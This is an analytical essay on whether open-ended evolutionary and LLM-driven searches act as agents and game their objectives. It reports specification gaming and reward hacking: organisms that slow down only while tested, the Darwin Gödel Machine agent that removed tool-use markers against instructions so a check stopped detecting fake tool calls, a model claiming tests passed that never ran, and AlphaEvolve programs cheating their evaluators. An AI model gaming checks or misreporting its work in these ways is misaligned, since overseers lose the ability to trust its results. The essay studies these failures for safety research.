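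Much of this is right, and it explains why it is so hard to discuss these programs without saying that they want things. But saying that a program "wants a high score" also implies things that are false. A student who wants a high mark can study, bribe the examiner, ask for a later date or switch to an easier course. A breeding program can only copy candidates and vary them, though it may still end up with something that looks like bribery. If a candidate happens to tamper with the scoring code while it runs, its score goes up, and the tampering spreads. A student can think of the bribe, but the search can reach tampering only through a small change to a candidate it already has, and it will discard the first clumsy version unless that version raises the score at once. Anyone who predicts the search by imagining a cunning student will expect some tricks that never appear and may miss others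 that no student would have thought of.

The objection also fits novelty search poorly. Although the program can be described as seeking high novelty scores, each success makes similar later results less novel, and the program shows no sign of limiting its successes to keep its scores high.

### When a language model proposes the changes

The variation discussed so far has been blind, with random mutations that aren't aimed at anything, but a language model often rewrites a program to achieve a particular result. In a system such as AlphaEvolve, the model may reason from earlier results that a certain loop is slow and that replacing it will raise the score. If the model is told that the evaluator now rewards short code, it will propose different changes before any new candidate has run. The model is choosing changes for their expected effects, so it passes Kenton's test on its own, without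 the selection rule.

So this loop contains an agent, or something close to one. Is the loop itself an agent? Demski notes that any clever search contains a controller, because something must decide which candidate to try next, and each trial uses computing that the search can't get back. A language model is an extreme case of such a controller. In the simplest version of such a system, though, the model plans only one step at a time. The next call starts from another parent, with no record of the previous call's reasoning. The rule that picks parents and keeps scores does no planning.

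That picture is not always accurate. An archive of programs is also a memory, and a model that writes comments into its code can leave notes for later calls. The calls are also less independent than random mutations, because they usually go to the same model. If the model tends to produce a certain kind of solution, thousands of calls will share that tendency and push the population in one direction without exchanging any messages. Whether this counts as a plan is partly a matter of definition, but it could affect the search in much the same way as a plan would.

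A harm counts as danger without agents only if we can explain it without the model's reasons. In the hospital example, a language model might have proposed the faulty shortcut in the dosing code because it made the code faster, and the shortcut then passed the tests. A random mutation could have made the same edit, after a far longer wait, and selection would have kept it for the same reason. We can then explain the deaths without mentioning the model's thinking. But if the model noticed that the tests contained no unusual patients and made the edit because it expected nobody to catch the error, that expectation is part of the explanation. An investigator who had only the final program might be unable to tell which of these had happened.

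### Three levels of incentives

A process that is not an agent can still produce agents, as natural selection did. When a search produces agents that can learn, those agents come to pursue things of their own. Ecoffet and colleagues call these *agent incentives* and treat them as a third level, after the ideal objective and the explicit incentives.

Ecoffet and colleagues analyse biological evolution as if somebody had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence, which is the ideal objective. The explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, which seems unrelated to intelligence. The agent incentives are human desires. Hunger led our ancestors to eat and sexual desire led them to have children, so both served the explicit incentive in the conditions where they evolved. Conditions then changed. They observe that in rich countries more people die of obesity or drug addiction than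 of starvation, and that birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

Ecoffet and colleagues think a gap like this may be desirable in open-ended search, though much of AI safety research treats it as a failure to prevent. They argue that reason evolved because it helped people survive, and that people then used it to question their desires and build institutions for other ends. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth came from escaping the incentives of evolution, the search that produced us. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would eliminate love, justice and most of what makes life worth living as inefficient.

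The human example shows that agents can end up with aims other than those that selection rewarded, but it gives us very little reason to expect the new aims to be good. It is only one case, and the people who judge that humanity's departure from reproduction went well are using values that came from that departure. A species that had developed horrible values might be just as pleased with itself.

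Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, expected safety work on open-ended search to look very similar to safety work on deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by rewarding good results. He thought the two would differ in difficulty but not in kind. That seems reasonable for searches that produce agents, and it gives some justification for borrowing results from reinforcement learning. It does not apply to the 20-metre lens. A lens has no incentives, so nothing exists at the third level, and whatever went wrong lies between what the designers hoped for and what they specified.

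### Why a search might produce something that plans

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examine why selection would favour a product with goals if a good set of reflexes can earn a high score. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no such search; the people who designed it did the optimizing. The robot-breeding program is an optimizer by this definition, even though it fails most tests of agency, so "optimizer" and "agent" are not interchangeable.

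An optimizer sometimes finds another optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call this learned optimization, with the outer search as the *base optimizer* and its product as a *mesa-optimizer*. The worry is that the mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used to select it. Selection acts on what candidates do during evaluation, so it can't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same behaviour there. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

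Running right may be a reflex rather than a goal. Similarly, a product of the search that scores well by odd means may not be pursuing a goal. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, where a model gets high reward by actions its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, where it reasons about what would get high reward and acts on the answer. A well-known game-playing agent that steered its boat in endless circles because that brought in reward was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a reward model to reason about.

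Hubinger and colleagues use a small piece of mathematics to suggest when planning pays. Suppose that a search has a fixed budget P of optimising effort, and that its product has to do well in N different situations. The search can spend effort on working out good behaviour for each situation in advance. Or it can build a product that does the working out for itself when a situation comes up. Building a product that can do an amount x of its own optimising costs f(x), and the search divides the rest of the budget among the N situations. The effort that goes into each situation is then

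x + (P − f(x)) / N

The effort applied to each situation is largest when f′(x), the extra effort needed to add a little more planning to the product, equals N, the number of situations. Suppose, arbitrarily, that f(x) is x² and the total effort P is 10,000. With two situations, the best x is 1, so the search should do nearly everything in advance. With 100 situations, the best x is 50. This uses a quarter of P but raises the effort in each situation to 125, compared with 100 for a product that does no planning. The gain comes from building the planning ability once and using it in every situation.

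A search may be unable to reach a design that the model shows is worth building. An evolutionary algorithm proceeds by small changes, and a partly evolved planner may perform worse than a decent reflex, in which case the algorithm discards it. Whatever the search produces also needs enough memory and running time to plan. The small networks that steered Lehman and Stanley's maze robots probably didn't compare routes.

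### Does variety favour goals?

Recent research on language models has reached a similar idea. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

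If 1,000 practice attempts are spread over ten tasks, each task gets 100, which may be enough to learn a trick that works only on that task. With 500 tasks, each gets only two, but a habit that helps on every task still gets practice from all 1,000. Working out what the grader is looking for might be such a habit.

*Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy model, describes when reasoning about reward can take over. In the model, each attempt at a task either includes this reasoning or uses a direct method without it. Skill at each approach rises faster the more often the system uses it, and progress on one task partly carries over to similar tasks. With only one task, reasoning about reward can take over if it starts out more effective and the direct method doesn't catch up too fast. It can also take over from an equal start if its skill improves much more quickly. Adding tasks helps it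 further if it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills do. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more tasks it needs to take over, and the boundary between success and failure was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The post acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a system that is also reasoning about reward. A commenter raises what may be the most important qualification, which is that arithmetic probably generalises very well too but isn't reward-seeking. Variety favours general strategies, and only some of these consist of pursuing a goal, while others are just useful skills.

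Experiments on real models provide only indirect evidence on this. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Neither experiment compared training on few tasks with training on many, so the prediction about variety remains largely theoretical.

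### How far this carries over to open-ended search

The underlying arithmetic of selection applies to any search that copies some candidates more than others. It goes back to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. In its simplest form, with perfect inheritance, the equation reads

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with number of copies ÷ average number of copies

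Suppose half of a population has some trait, and those with it leave 1.2 copies each on average while the others leave 0.8. The covariance between having the trait and the number of copies is 0.1, and the average number of copies is 1, so the trait's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The equation applies whatever the reason for the link between the trait and success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to track traits that spread in language models although the reward never targets them, and notes that Altenberg applied the same equation to genetic algorithms in 1995. A search could therefore make goal pursuit more common without anybody rewarding it, because the candidates that pursued goals also scored well.

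But a trait has to exist before it can spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports more accurate predictions of how behaviours change in reinforcement learning when two quantities are combined: how common a behaviour was beforehand and how much advantage the reward gave it. In the training method it describes, the push towards a behaviour in each batch is proportional to the product of the two, so a behaviour that never occurs gets no push, however well it would have done. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also stresses the starting point and describes a rich-get-richer dynamic. An evolutionary run that begins with random networks has no reasoning about scores for selection to work on, but one that begins with a language model probably has some from the first round, because the model has learned from human writing, which says a good deal about exams,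 graders and how to please them.

The larger difference is whether a single system faces all the tasks. In the training that Apollo Research studies, one model trains on all of them. In POET, every course has its own walker, and a walker on a course full of stairs needs to be good at stairs. MAP-Elites protects specialists even more, because the best slow crawler never competes with a runner. A search can therefore contain an enormous range of tasks while each of its products faces hardly any of them, and then the argument from variety doesn't apply. POET weakens this protection somewhat by transferring walkers between courses. The argument applies much better to an OMNI-style search, where a single agent faces all the tasks, and to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which judges its coding agents on many different repairs.

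The argument also needs a constant reward for a product to seek, and novelty search does not provide one. The nearest equivalent would be for a robot to work out where no robot had stopped before and go there, but maze robots cannot sense the archive. Doncieux and colleagues found that novelty search favours having widely varied offspring. This is a general strategy of a sort, but it belongs to the lineage, and no individual robot pursues it.

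The situation would change if the search's products could learn how it selects among them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a trained AI might pursue any of several things because training favours pursuing them, and that reward is only one of these, with no special status. In a search with an archive, the corresponding aim would be to be chosen as a parent. A walker can't represent that aim, but a coding agent that reads the files around it might, and it could adapt its behaviour to the rule for picking parents even if it couldn't change the rule.

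## What do the surprising results of evolutionary algorithms show?

A coding agent might adapt to a selection rule by reading about it, but much simpler products of a search can adapt to a rule they cannot represent. Charles Ofria encountered this while studying how digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. An organism could get ahead by being robust to harmful mutations, or by performing tasks that made its code run faster so that it copied itself sooner. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. After each mutation, his system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

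Replication rates held steady at first and then began to climb. Ofria discovered that every test used the same inputs and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them, so they passed the test but replicated quickly everywhere else. He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, but rates still rose because some organisms now performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. Finally, Ofria tracked replication rates along each family line and deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

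The test removed mutants that copied themselves quickly during it, so the only fast organisms left were those that happened to slow down while being tested. People might say these organisms hid their speed from the examiner, but this explanation doesn't require any intention to hide.

### Passing the test without doing the job

Lehman and colleagues tell this story in their 2018 collection. They asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers and chose 32, which they call a "greatest hits" selection. The people behind the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Most had previously circulated by word of mouth, since researchers tend to fix the problem and publish the run that worked.

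The collection has four categories: scores or tests that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted, software or hardware bugs that a search exploited, valid solutions that nobody expected, and results that resemble biology. Many cases in the first two are examples of *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of a score or test while defeating its purpose. (Recent papers on language models usually call it reward hacking.)

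Some of the clearest examples come from GenProg, which repairs faulty code by evolving patches and giving more offspring to the versions that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no elements out of order. In another project, researchers limited programs' processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none.

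A different repair experiment scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran. With nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave full marks to that program and to all the others, which had done nothing unusual but were scored against the same files.

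In 1997 Robert Feldt used a simulator to try to evolve software that would stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted fast braking with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator could store numbers only up to a certain size, and larger ones rolled over to zero. It could therefore record an enormous braking force as zero and give the software a perfect score.

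William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to use an evolutionary algorithm to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. They patched the model to rule this out. The algorithm then found arrangements that scored extremely well but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

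### Getting around a restriction

Two cases used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate for each kind of behaviour. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage, so they first evolved many different gaits in simulation. They sorted the gaits into a grid by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground, and the team assumed it would stay empty. The search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait is valid, since the robot does walk, and it might be useful to a robot with damaged feet.

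In the second case, a team led by Ecarlat used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. But the search found movements in which the arm pushed the box towards its own base and then swept across the table fast enough to force the fingers open around the box. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

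The gripper result is more relevant to safety than the elbow result because the researchers had deliberately removed an ability and a search for variety restored it. The search did not represent the restriction as an obstacle. A controller filled an empty cell if it moved the box to a new part of the table, and gripping the box was one way to do that.

Evolved circuits went further by using physical effects that nobody had modeled. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip to produce a circuit that could distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations he had one that did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperatures found in his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled components that had no connection to the main circuit, which he assumed were irrelevant,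 the circuit performed worse. According to Lehman and colleagues, it had come to depend on subtle electromagnetic coupling.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a similar result in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. One of the circuits instead worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them.

You can test a simulated design on real equipment and see whether it fails. Thompson's circuit had already passed such a test, but it depended on conditions nobody had thought to record. If an engineer had copied it to a second chip or moved it to a warmer room, it could have failed in a way the wiring diagram did not explain.

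### How much the stories can support

Almost every story in the categories for faulty scores and exploited bugs comes from a search with a score that somebody wrote. Ofria's self-copying organisms are an exception in the first category, and the gripper is an exception in the second. The rest, including the sorting program, the aircraft and the carbon atoms, are examples of optimisation without an agent. Each search had a definite target and met it in a way that was useless to the person who set it. We can learn very little from these cases about what a search does without a target.

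In another example from the collection, some organisms in Avida, a world of self-copying programs, doubled the length of their code because of a quirk in their copying loop. The loop checked whether it had finished only after every two copying instructions, so an organism with an odd number of instructions could run past its own end and copy everything again. Tierra's parasites are another example, as is Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing which ones have offspring. Kenneth Stanley was breeding variations on an alien face there when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. A few generations later he had a picture of a car, and the experience gave him the idea for novelty search.

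These surprises differ from specification gaming because they did not defeat anyone's specification. Stanley, for example, had not asked for a car. The surprises support the claim that search without a fixed target produces things its users did not foresee, but the results were only pictures and small programs, and in Picbreeder a person chose every parent.

One well-documented effect, which researchers call bloat, doesn't fit neatly into either group. In early experiments on evolving programs, the programs grew until testing them became very slow, even though the experimenters' score did not reward size. Most of the added code did nothing. It spread because random changes usually damage a program but do no harm when they land in useless code, so bloated programs had more offspring that worked as well as their parents. Something similar happened when researchers let mutation rates evolve,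 expecting better results. Mutation is usually harmful in the short run, so the rates fell until mutation stopped, and progress stopped with it. A search with a written score can therefore also select for traits that the score does not reward.

### The missing denominator

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common. Their stories can't establish this, because the researchers selected surprising cases and had no count of the runs in which nothing surprising happened. Ninety submissions from several decades of research could represent a large share of all experiments or a tiny one. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how often researchers are surprised, and suggest a survey. They also warn that hindsight may make it hard for a reader who knows that the simulator overflowed to believe that anyone missed it.

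Other biases work in the opposite direction. Researchers rarely publish their failed runs, and some stories must have been lost when people retired. More importantly, researchers can't submit anecdotes about exploits they never noticed. Feldt became suspicious because his results were far too good too soon on a problem he knew was hard. If the overflow had improved the scores by a few per cent over several hundred generations, it would have looked like ordinary progress. The collection therefore over-represents funny or blatant exploits, which may be the least dangerous kind.

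None of the 32 stories involves serious harm. The worst damage was to the experiments, such as the deleted text files. In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one player affected programs outside the search. It won by placing a piece so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed. Outside the laboratory, a table that Peter Bentley evolved was used for nearly two decades, and clubs played his evolved dance music without telling anyone where it came from.

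If somebody had installed the landing software on a carrier, it could have caused deaths in the same way as the hospital's dosing code. But Feldt found the bug, so the case shows only that deaths could happen this way, not how likely people are to install such software.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Similar problems turned up in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. Zhang and colleagues started it with a single agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. At each of the 80 steps, an agent chosen as the parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent then attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. Only the most promising agents attempt 200 in total, because testing every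 agent on that many tasks would cost too much.

Besides the rise from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Sensible changes let later agents view part of a file instead of the whole thing, replace a single passage without rewriting the rest, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

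Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. The search did less well when it always built on its latest agent, and also when the original agent made all the changes. These comparisons support the idea that poor results can be useful stepping stones, at least in this system. A run took about two weeks and was expensive, which limits how often anyone can repeat it.

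The language models, the benchmark, and the rules for parents and the archive stayed fixed. In Ren and colleagues' terms, the search improved the scaffold around the model, meaning its prompts, tools and control logic. Later work has loosened these restrictions. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes *Hyperagents*, a 2026 system that puts the agent that does the task and the agent that edits it in one program, so that the editing procedure can also be changed.

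In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe using the system to fix a fault in its language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote a fake tool call and an invented result. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any. To detect fake calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding fake calls, and up to two if it also used tools every time it called the model.

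Agent 96 in the archive scored 1.67 by detecting and removing pretend calls. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes in its ancestry. Its parent had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Without the markers, the check detected no pretend calls, but the underlying fault remained.

It is hard to say whether this counts as gaming by an agent. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during the rewriting step. Comments in the changed code describe the edit as a move to a more structured record of tool use, which a programmer might make for tidiness. If that was the only reason for the edit, it disabled the check by accident and was selected because it scored well. But the model might have guessed what the markers were for. Zhang and colleagues found that this sort of gaming was more frequent when agents could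 see the checking code, which suggests that the model's knowledge of the check matters in at least some cases.

### Exploited evaluators in recent systems

AlphaEvolve has produced new mathematics, but it has also exploited its evaluators. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work on 67 problems. One cause was that evaluators tested only a limited number of points when a condition had to hold everywhere. For example, if a problem asks for a function that never falls below zero and the evaluator checks a thousand points, a program can return a function that is positive at all of them and negative in between. Another cause was a cheap language model that gave unreliable answers.

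*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. It describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but does not give a percentage. In one experiment, the system wrote its own version of a list and changed what "length" meant for it, so an evaluator checking the length would get whatever number the program supplied. A model in the interface looked for known loopholes before each run and caught many of the common ones, but new ones still appeared during the runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

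*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a case that is less ingenious but more useful for the question of danger without agents. When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for each piece of the text, which takes up memory. The project used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to evolve rules for deciding which results to keep. Two of four early runs scored 95.6, the same as a model that discards nothing. The evolved code ranked the stored results correctly but did not cut the list down to the top few, so it kept everything. The evaluator did not check how many results the code kept.

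Programmers often leave out steps like this. Selection preserved the mistake because it raised the score, which explains the result without supposing that the language model was trying to cheat. A user who looked only at the score would have thought the rule compressed the store without any drawback. The researchers fixed the evaluator, but in a later run they had to discard another program because it had changed code marked as protected. OpenEvolve did not enforce those markers when it applied the changes.

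An exploit can also take over a run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a single program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that most new programs inherit its trick, which makes the rest of the search worthless. This resembles the case of the deleted text files, except that those candidates shared a broken evaluator rather than an ancestor.

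The information that helps a model improve a program may also help it exploit the test. *Evo-Bench* (2026) examines systems in which one model rewrites the code around another. To work out why an attempt failed, the rewriting model needs to see transcripts, scores and expected answers. It could then pass those answers to the second model. To prevent this, *Evo-Bench* separates the two models' working areas and removes the answers from what the second model can see.

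### Do better proposers make this rarer?

When mutation is blind, strange results come mostly from the search. If a language model proposes the changes, it is harder to tell how much comes from the search and how much from the model. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that asking a model for many independent solutions can often match evolutionary search while using a fraction of the text. If much of the performance comes from the model, some of the gaming may too, and it might appear even without selection or breeding.

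Some evidence suggests that stronger systems game their tests less. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes models that learned machine-learning engineering by reinforcement learning, and reports that reward hacking was a particular problem with the smaller models on difficult tasks. In a typical example, a model shuffled the sample answer file that came with a task and submitted it. This pattern makes sense if a model that can't solve a problem has no honest way to raise its score. If so, strong models would also game their tests whenever people gave them problems that were hard for them, as mathematicians do with AlphaEvolve.

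*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful measurement of gaming. The researchers' system, AIDE², spent eight days rewriting the code of a research agent, proposing 99 rewrites and keeping seven. The researchers asked agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents could see how fast each program ran on its own. The researchers then inserted the programs into training runs for three kinds of neural network and checked how much of the speedup remained.

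By this measure, the first agent gamed the test in 55 per cent of 38 cases, an agent from about halfway through the run in 39 per cent, and the final agent in 32 per cent. An agent that people had developed over two years also did so in 39 per cent. The selection rule did not reward this decline. The decline is encouraging, but from first to last it amounts to about nine cases, and all the evolved agents come from one run. The rewrites also changed only the code around the language model, so the result is about better scaffolding more than better models.

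The decline in gaming may be largely due to how the researchers chose which rewrites to keep. Agents worked from one set of scores, and the researchers selected among them using another set that the agents never saw, so a trick that raised only the visible score gave no advantage in selection. The final agent's instructions included a reminder that hidden data would determine the result. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which of the seven rewrites reduced the gaming, so the hidden scores may have caused most of the decline, and gaming might have increased if the researchers had selected on visible scores.

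They also found that the final agent had patched one task's scoring script, which used to crash on every test case if a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues remark that the system repaired the evaluator instead of exploiting it. I put less weight on that contrast. A crash presumably lowers an agent's score, so selection would favour the patch for the same reason it would favour a cheat. The patch was a legitimate fix, but it also means that a product of the search changed how its own hidden test ran.

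*Frontis-MA1* and AIDE² give some reason to expect fewer exploits, but other evidence suggests that the remaining ones will be harder to spot. An empty list or a robot that falls over instead of walking is obviously wrong, but a language model writes code that looks like a colleague's, with comments giving a plausible reason for each change. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve often got programs of more than a thousand lines. They mostly did not read these, relying instead on pictures of the results, charts of the scores and another model's summaries.

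Even people who read the code may not understand it. Srikanth and colleagues say that their evolved agents are complex and that it is unclear which parts improve performance and which are leftovers. One rule in the final agent was supposed to stop it from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when they replayed the rule on past runs, it had never changed a choice. In an older search, described in the 2018 collection, a swimming creature kept a tiny, useless fin on its back because mutation in that system could shrink a body part but never remove it. A useless safeguard can be harder to notice than a fin visible in a video, because it can look exactly like a working one.

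None of these studies compared the number of exploits the same search found with a weaker and a stronger proposer. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one, but they looked at the quality of the results and the number of calls. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls on one problem, and on a harder problem it could not find the most elaborate constructions. If a future comparison found fewer exploits with the stronger model, the researchers would still have to rule out that they had missed more of them. The AIDE² measurement partly avoids this problem because it tests whether the faster programs are still faster in use, however convincing their code looks.

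## Can anyone predict what an open-ended search will produce?

The AIDE² researchers found out whether a program was really faster by using it in a training run. This is reasonable for graphics code, because a slow program does little harm, but nobody would want to find out that a new molecule is poisonous by using it. When a search could produce dangerous artefacts, it matters how much people can predict about them beforehand.

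One influential definition of open-ended search requires a kind of unpredictability, but less of it than people sometimes imply when they call such search unpredictable by definition.

### A definition based on prediction

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended for an observer if the sequence of artefacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. The observer, a person or a program, sees the artefacts in order and builds a statistical model of them to predict later ones. The loss measures how bad each prediction is. Let ℓ(t, T) be the loss on artefact T for an observer who stopped learning after artefact t, and let E be the average over any randomness in the system.

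- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning can always expect a later artefact that is harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who has seen a longer history predicts the same artefact better.

Suppose that a system produces four artefacts and the average losses are as follows.

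| Observer stops learning after | Loss on artefact 2 | Loss on artefact 3 | Loss on artefact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Artefact 2 | – | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Artefact 3 | – | – | 0.8 |

Losses rise along each row that has more than one entry, as novelty requires. They decrease down each column, from 1.5 to 0.9 for artefact 3 and from 2.1 to 1.4 to 0.8 for artefact 4, as learnability requires. The table can't prove novelty, because that would require artefacts that are harder to predict to keep appearing after the fourth. Losses could also satisfy the novelty condition for ever while staying below a fixed limit, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on stay below 2.

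Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. If the television shows random static, the observer soon learns how static behaves, and nothing new follows. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, the observer keeps seeing something new, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help predict the next one.

Whether a search counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, while a mouse could learn nothing from it and a much more knowledgeable alien would find nothing new in it. The choice of loss matters too, because it determines which features of an artefact the observer tries to predict. For example, *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a vision-language model in place of a human viewer,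 and searches for simulated worlds whose images stay new according to that model.

According to Hughes and colleagues, AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself, counts as open-ended for human experts. Its play kept surprising people who had learned from its earlier versions. It always had the same goal, to win, so a system can be open-ended in this sense and still have a fixed objective. The experts could also predict very well that it would probably beat them.

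Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. A definition based on novelty and learnability therefore can't by itself imply growing danger. They instead consider how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call the environment open-ended if some agent can keep that amount growing in proportion to time. An environment with eight possible actions can't qualify, however large the rewards, because three bits are enough to specify any of the eight.

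### Does a safety certificate go out of date?

Sheth and colleagues build a safety argument on the definition from Hughes and colleagues, in a paper that they revised for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. They define the risk of an artefact as the harm that the observer expects from it, given what the observer knows at time t:

R_t(A) = E[harm of A | what the observer knows at time t]

An artefact is acceptably safe if its risk is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails if one future artefact is within the threshold and a later one exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, it would fail if the observer put the risk of artefact 3 at 0.002 and artefact 4 at 0.05. Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety in open-ended systems depends on time and that nobody can verify it once and for all at deployment.

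The conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the definition of open-endedness, which includes nothing about harm. A search that draws ever more intricate knots could be novel and learnable forever without producing anything dangerous. And if a machine works through a printed list of chemicals, the fourth of which is poisonous, certification fails at the fourth chemical even though anyone with the list could have predicted the machine's output perfectly. Open-endedness is therefore neither enough to make certification fail nor necessary for it. Sheth and colleagues have defined a kind of failure without deriving it. They acknowledge this for a parallel condition about human values, which they describe as "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone".

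The formula also doesn't cover the most worrying case, in which the observer puts the risk of artefact 4 at 0.002 as well and is badly wrong. It calculates both risks from what the observer knows at time t, so in the example the observer already thinks artefact 4 is too risky and can refuse to certify it. To show that novelty leads to badly wrong risk estimates, we would need a link between how hard an artefact is to predict and how hard its harm is to estimate.

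Sheth and colleagues come closest to making a link when they assume that a higher loss means a lower predicted probability. Under that assumption, there will always be later artefacts to which a frozen observer assigns a lower probability. But you can be sure about the feature you care about even when the exact outcome is extremely unlikely. For example, any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷, but every order contains four aces.

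They also contrast open-ended systems with reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some basis for prediction because high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. This difference is real but modest. Robert Feldt could predict from a fixed score that his aircraft-landing software would probably score well, but not that it would do so by causing a numeric overflow in the simulator.

The novelty condition describes an observer who has stopped learning, but a real reviewer can keep learning. In the table, an observer who updates after every artefact has losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 on the next one, so this observer's predictions improve. The definition doesn't guarantee that. If the losses in the second row were 1.2 and 1.8 and the loss in the third were 1.4, both conditions would still hold, but the updating observer's losses would rise from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.4. We therefore have to check,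 for each system, whether a learning observer keeps up. Keeping up on average also offers little protection if a single artefact can do irreversible damage.

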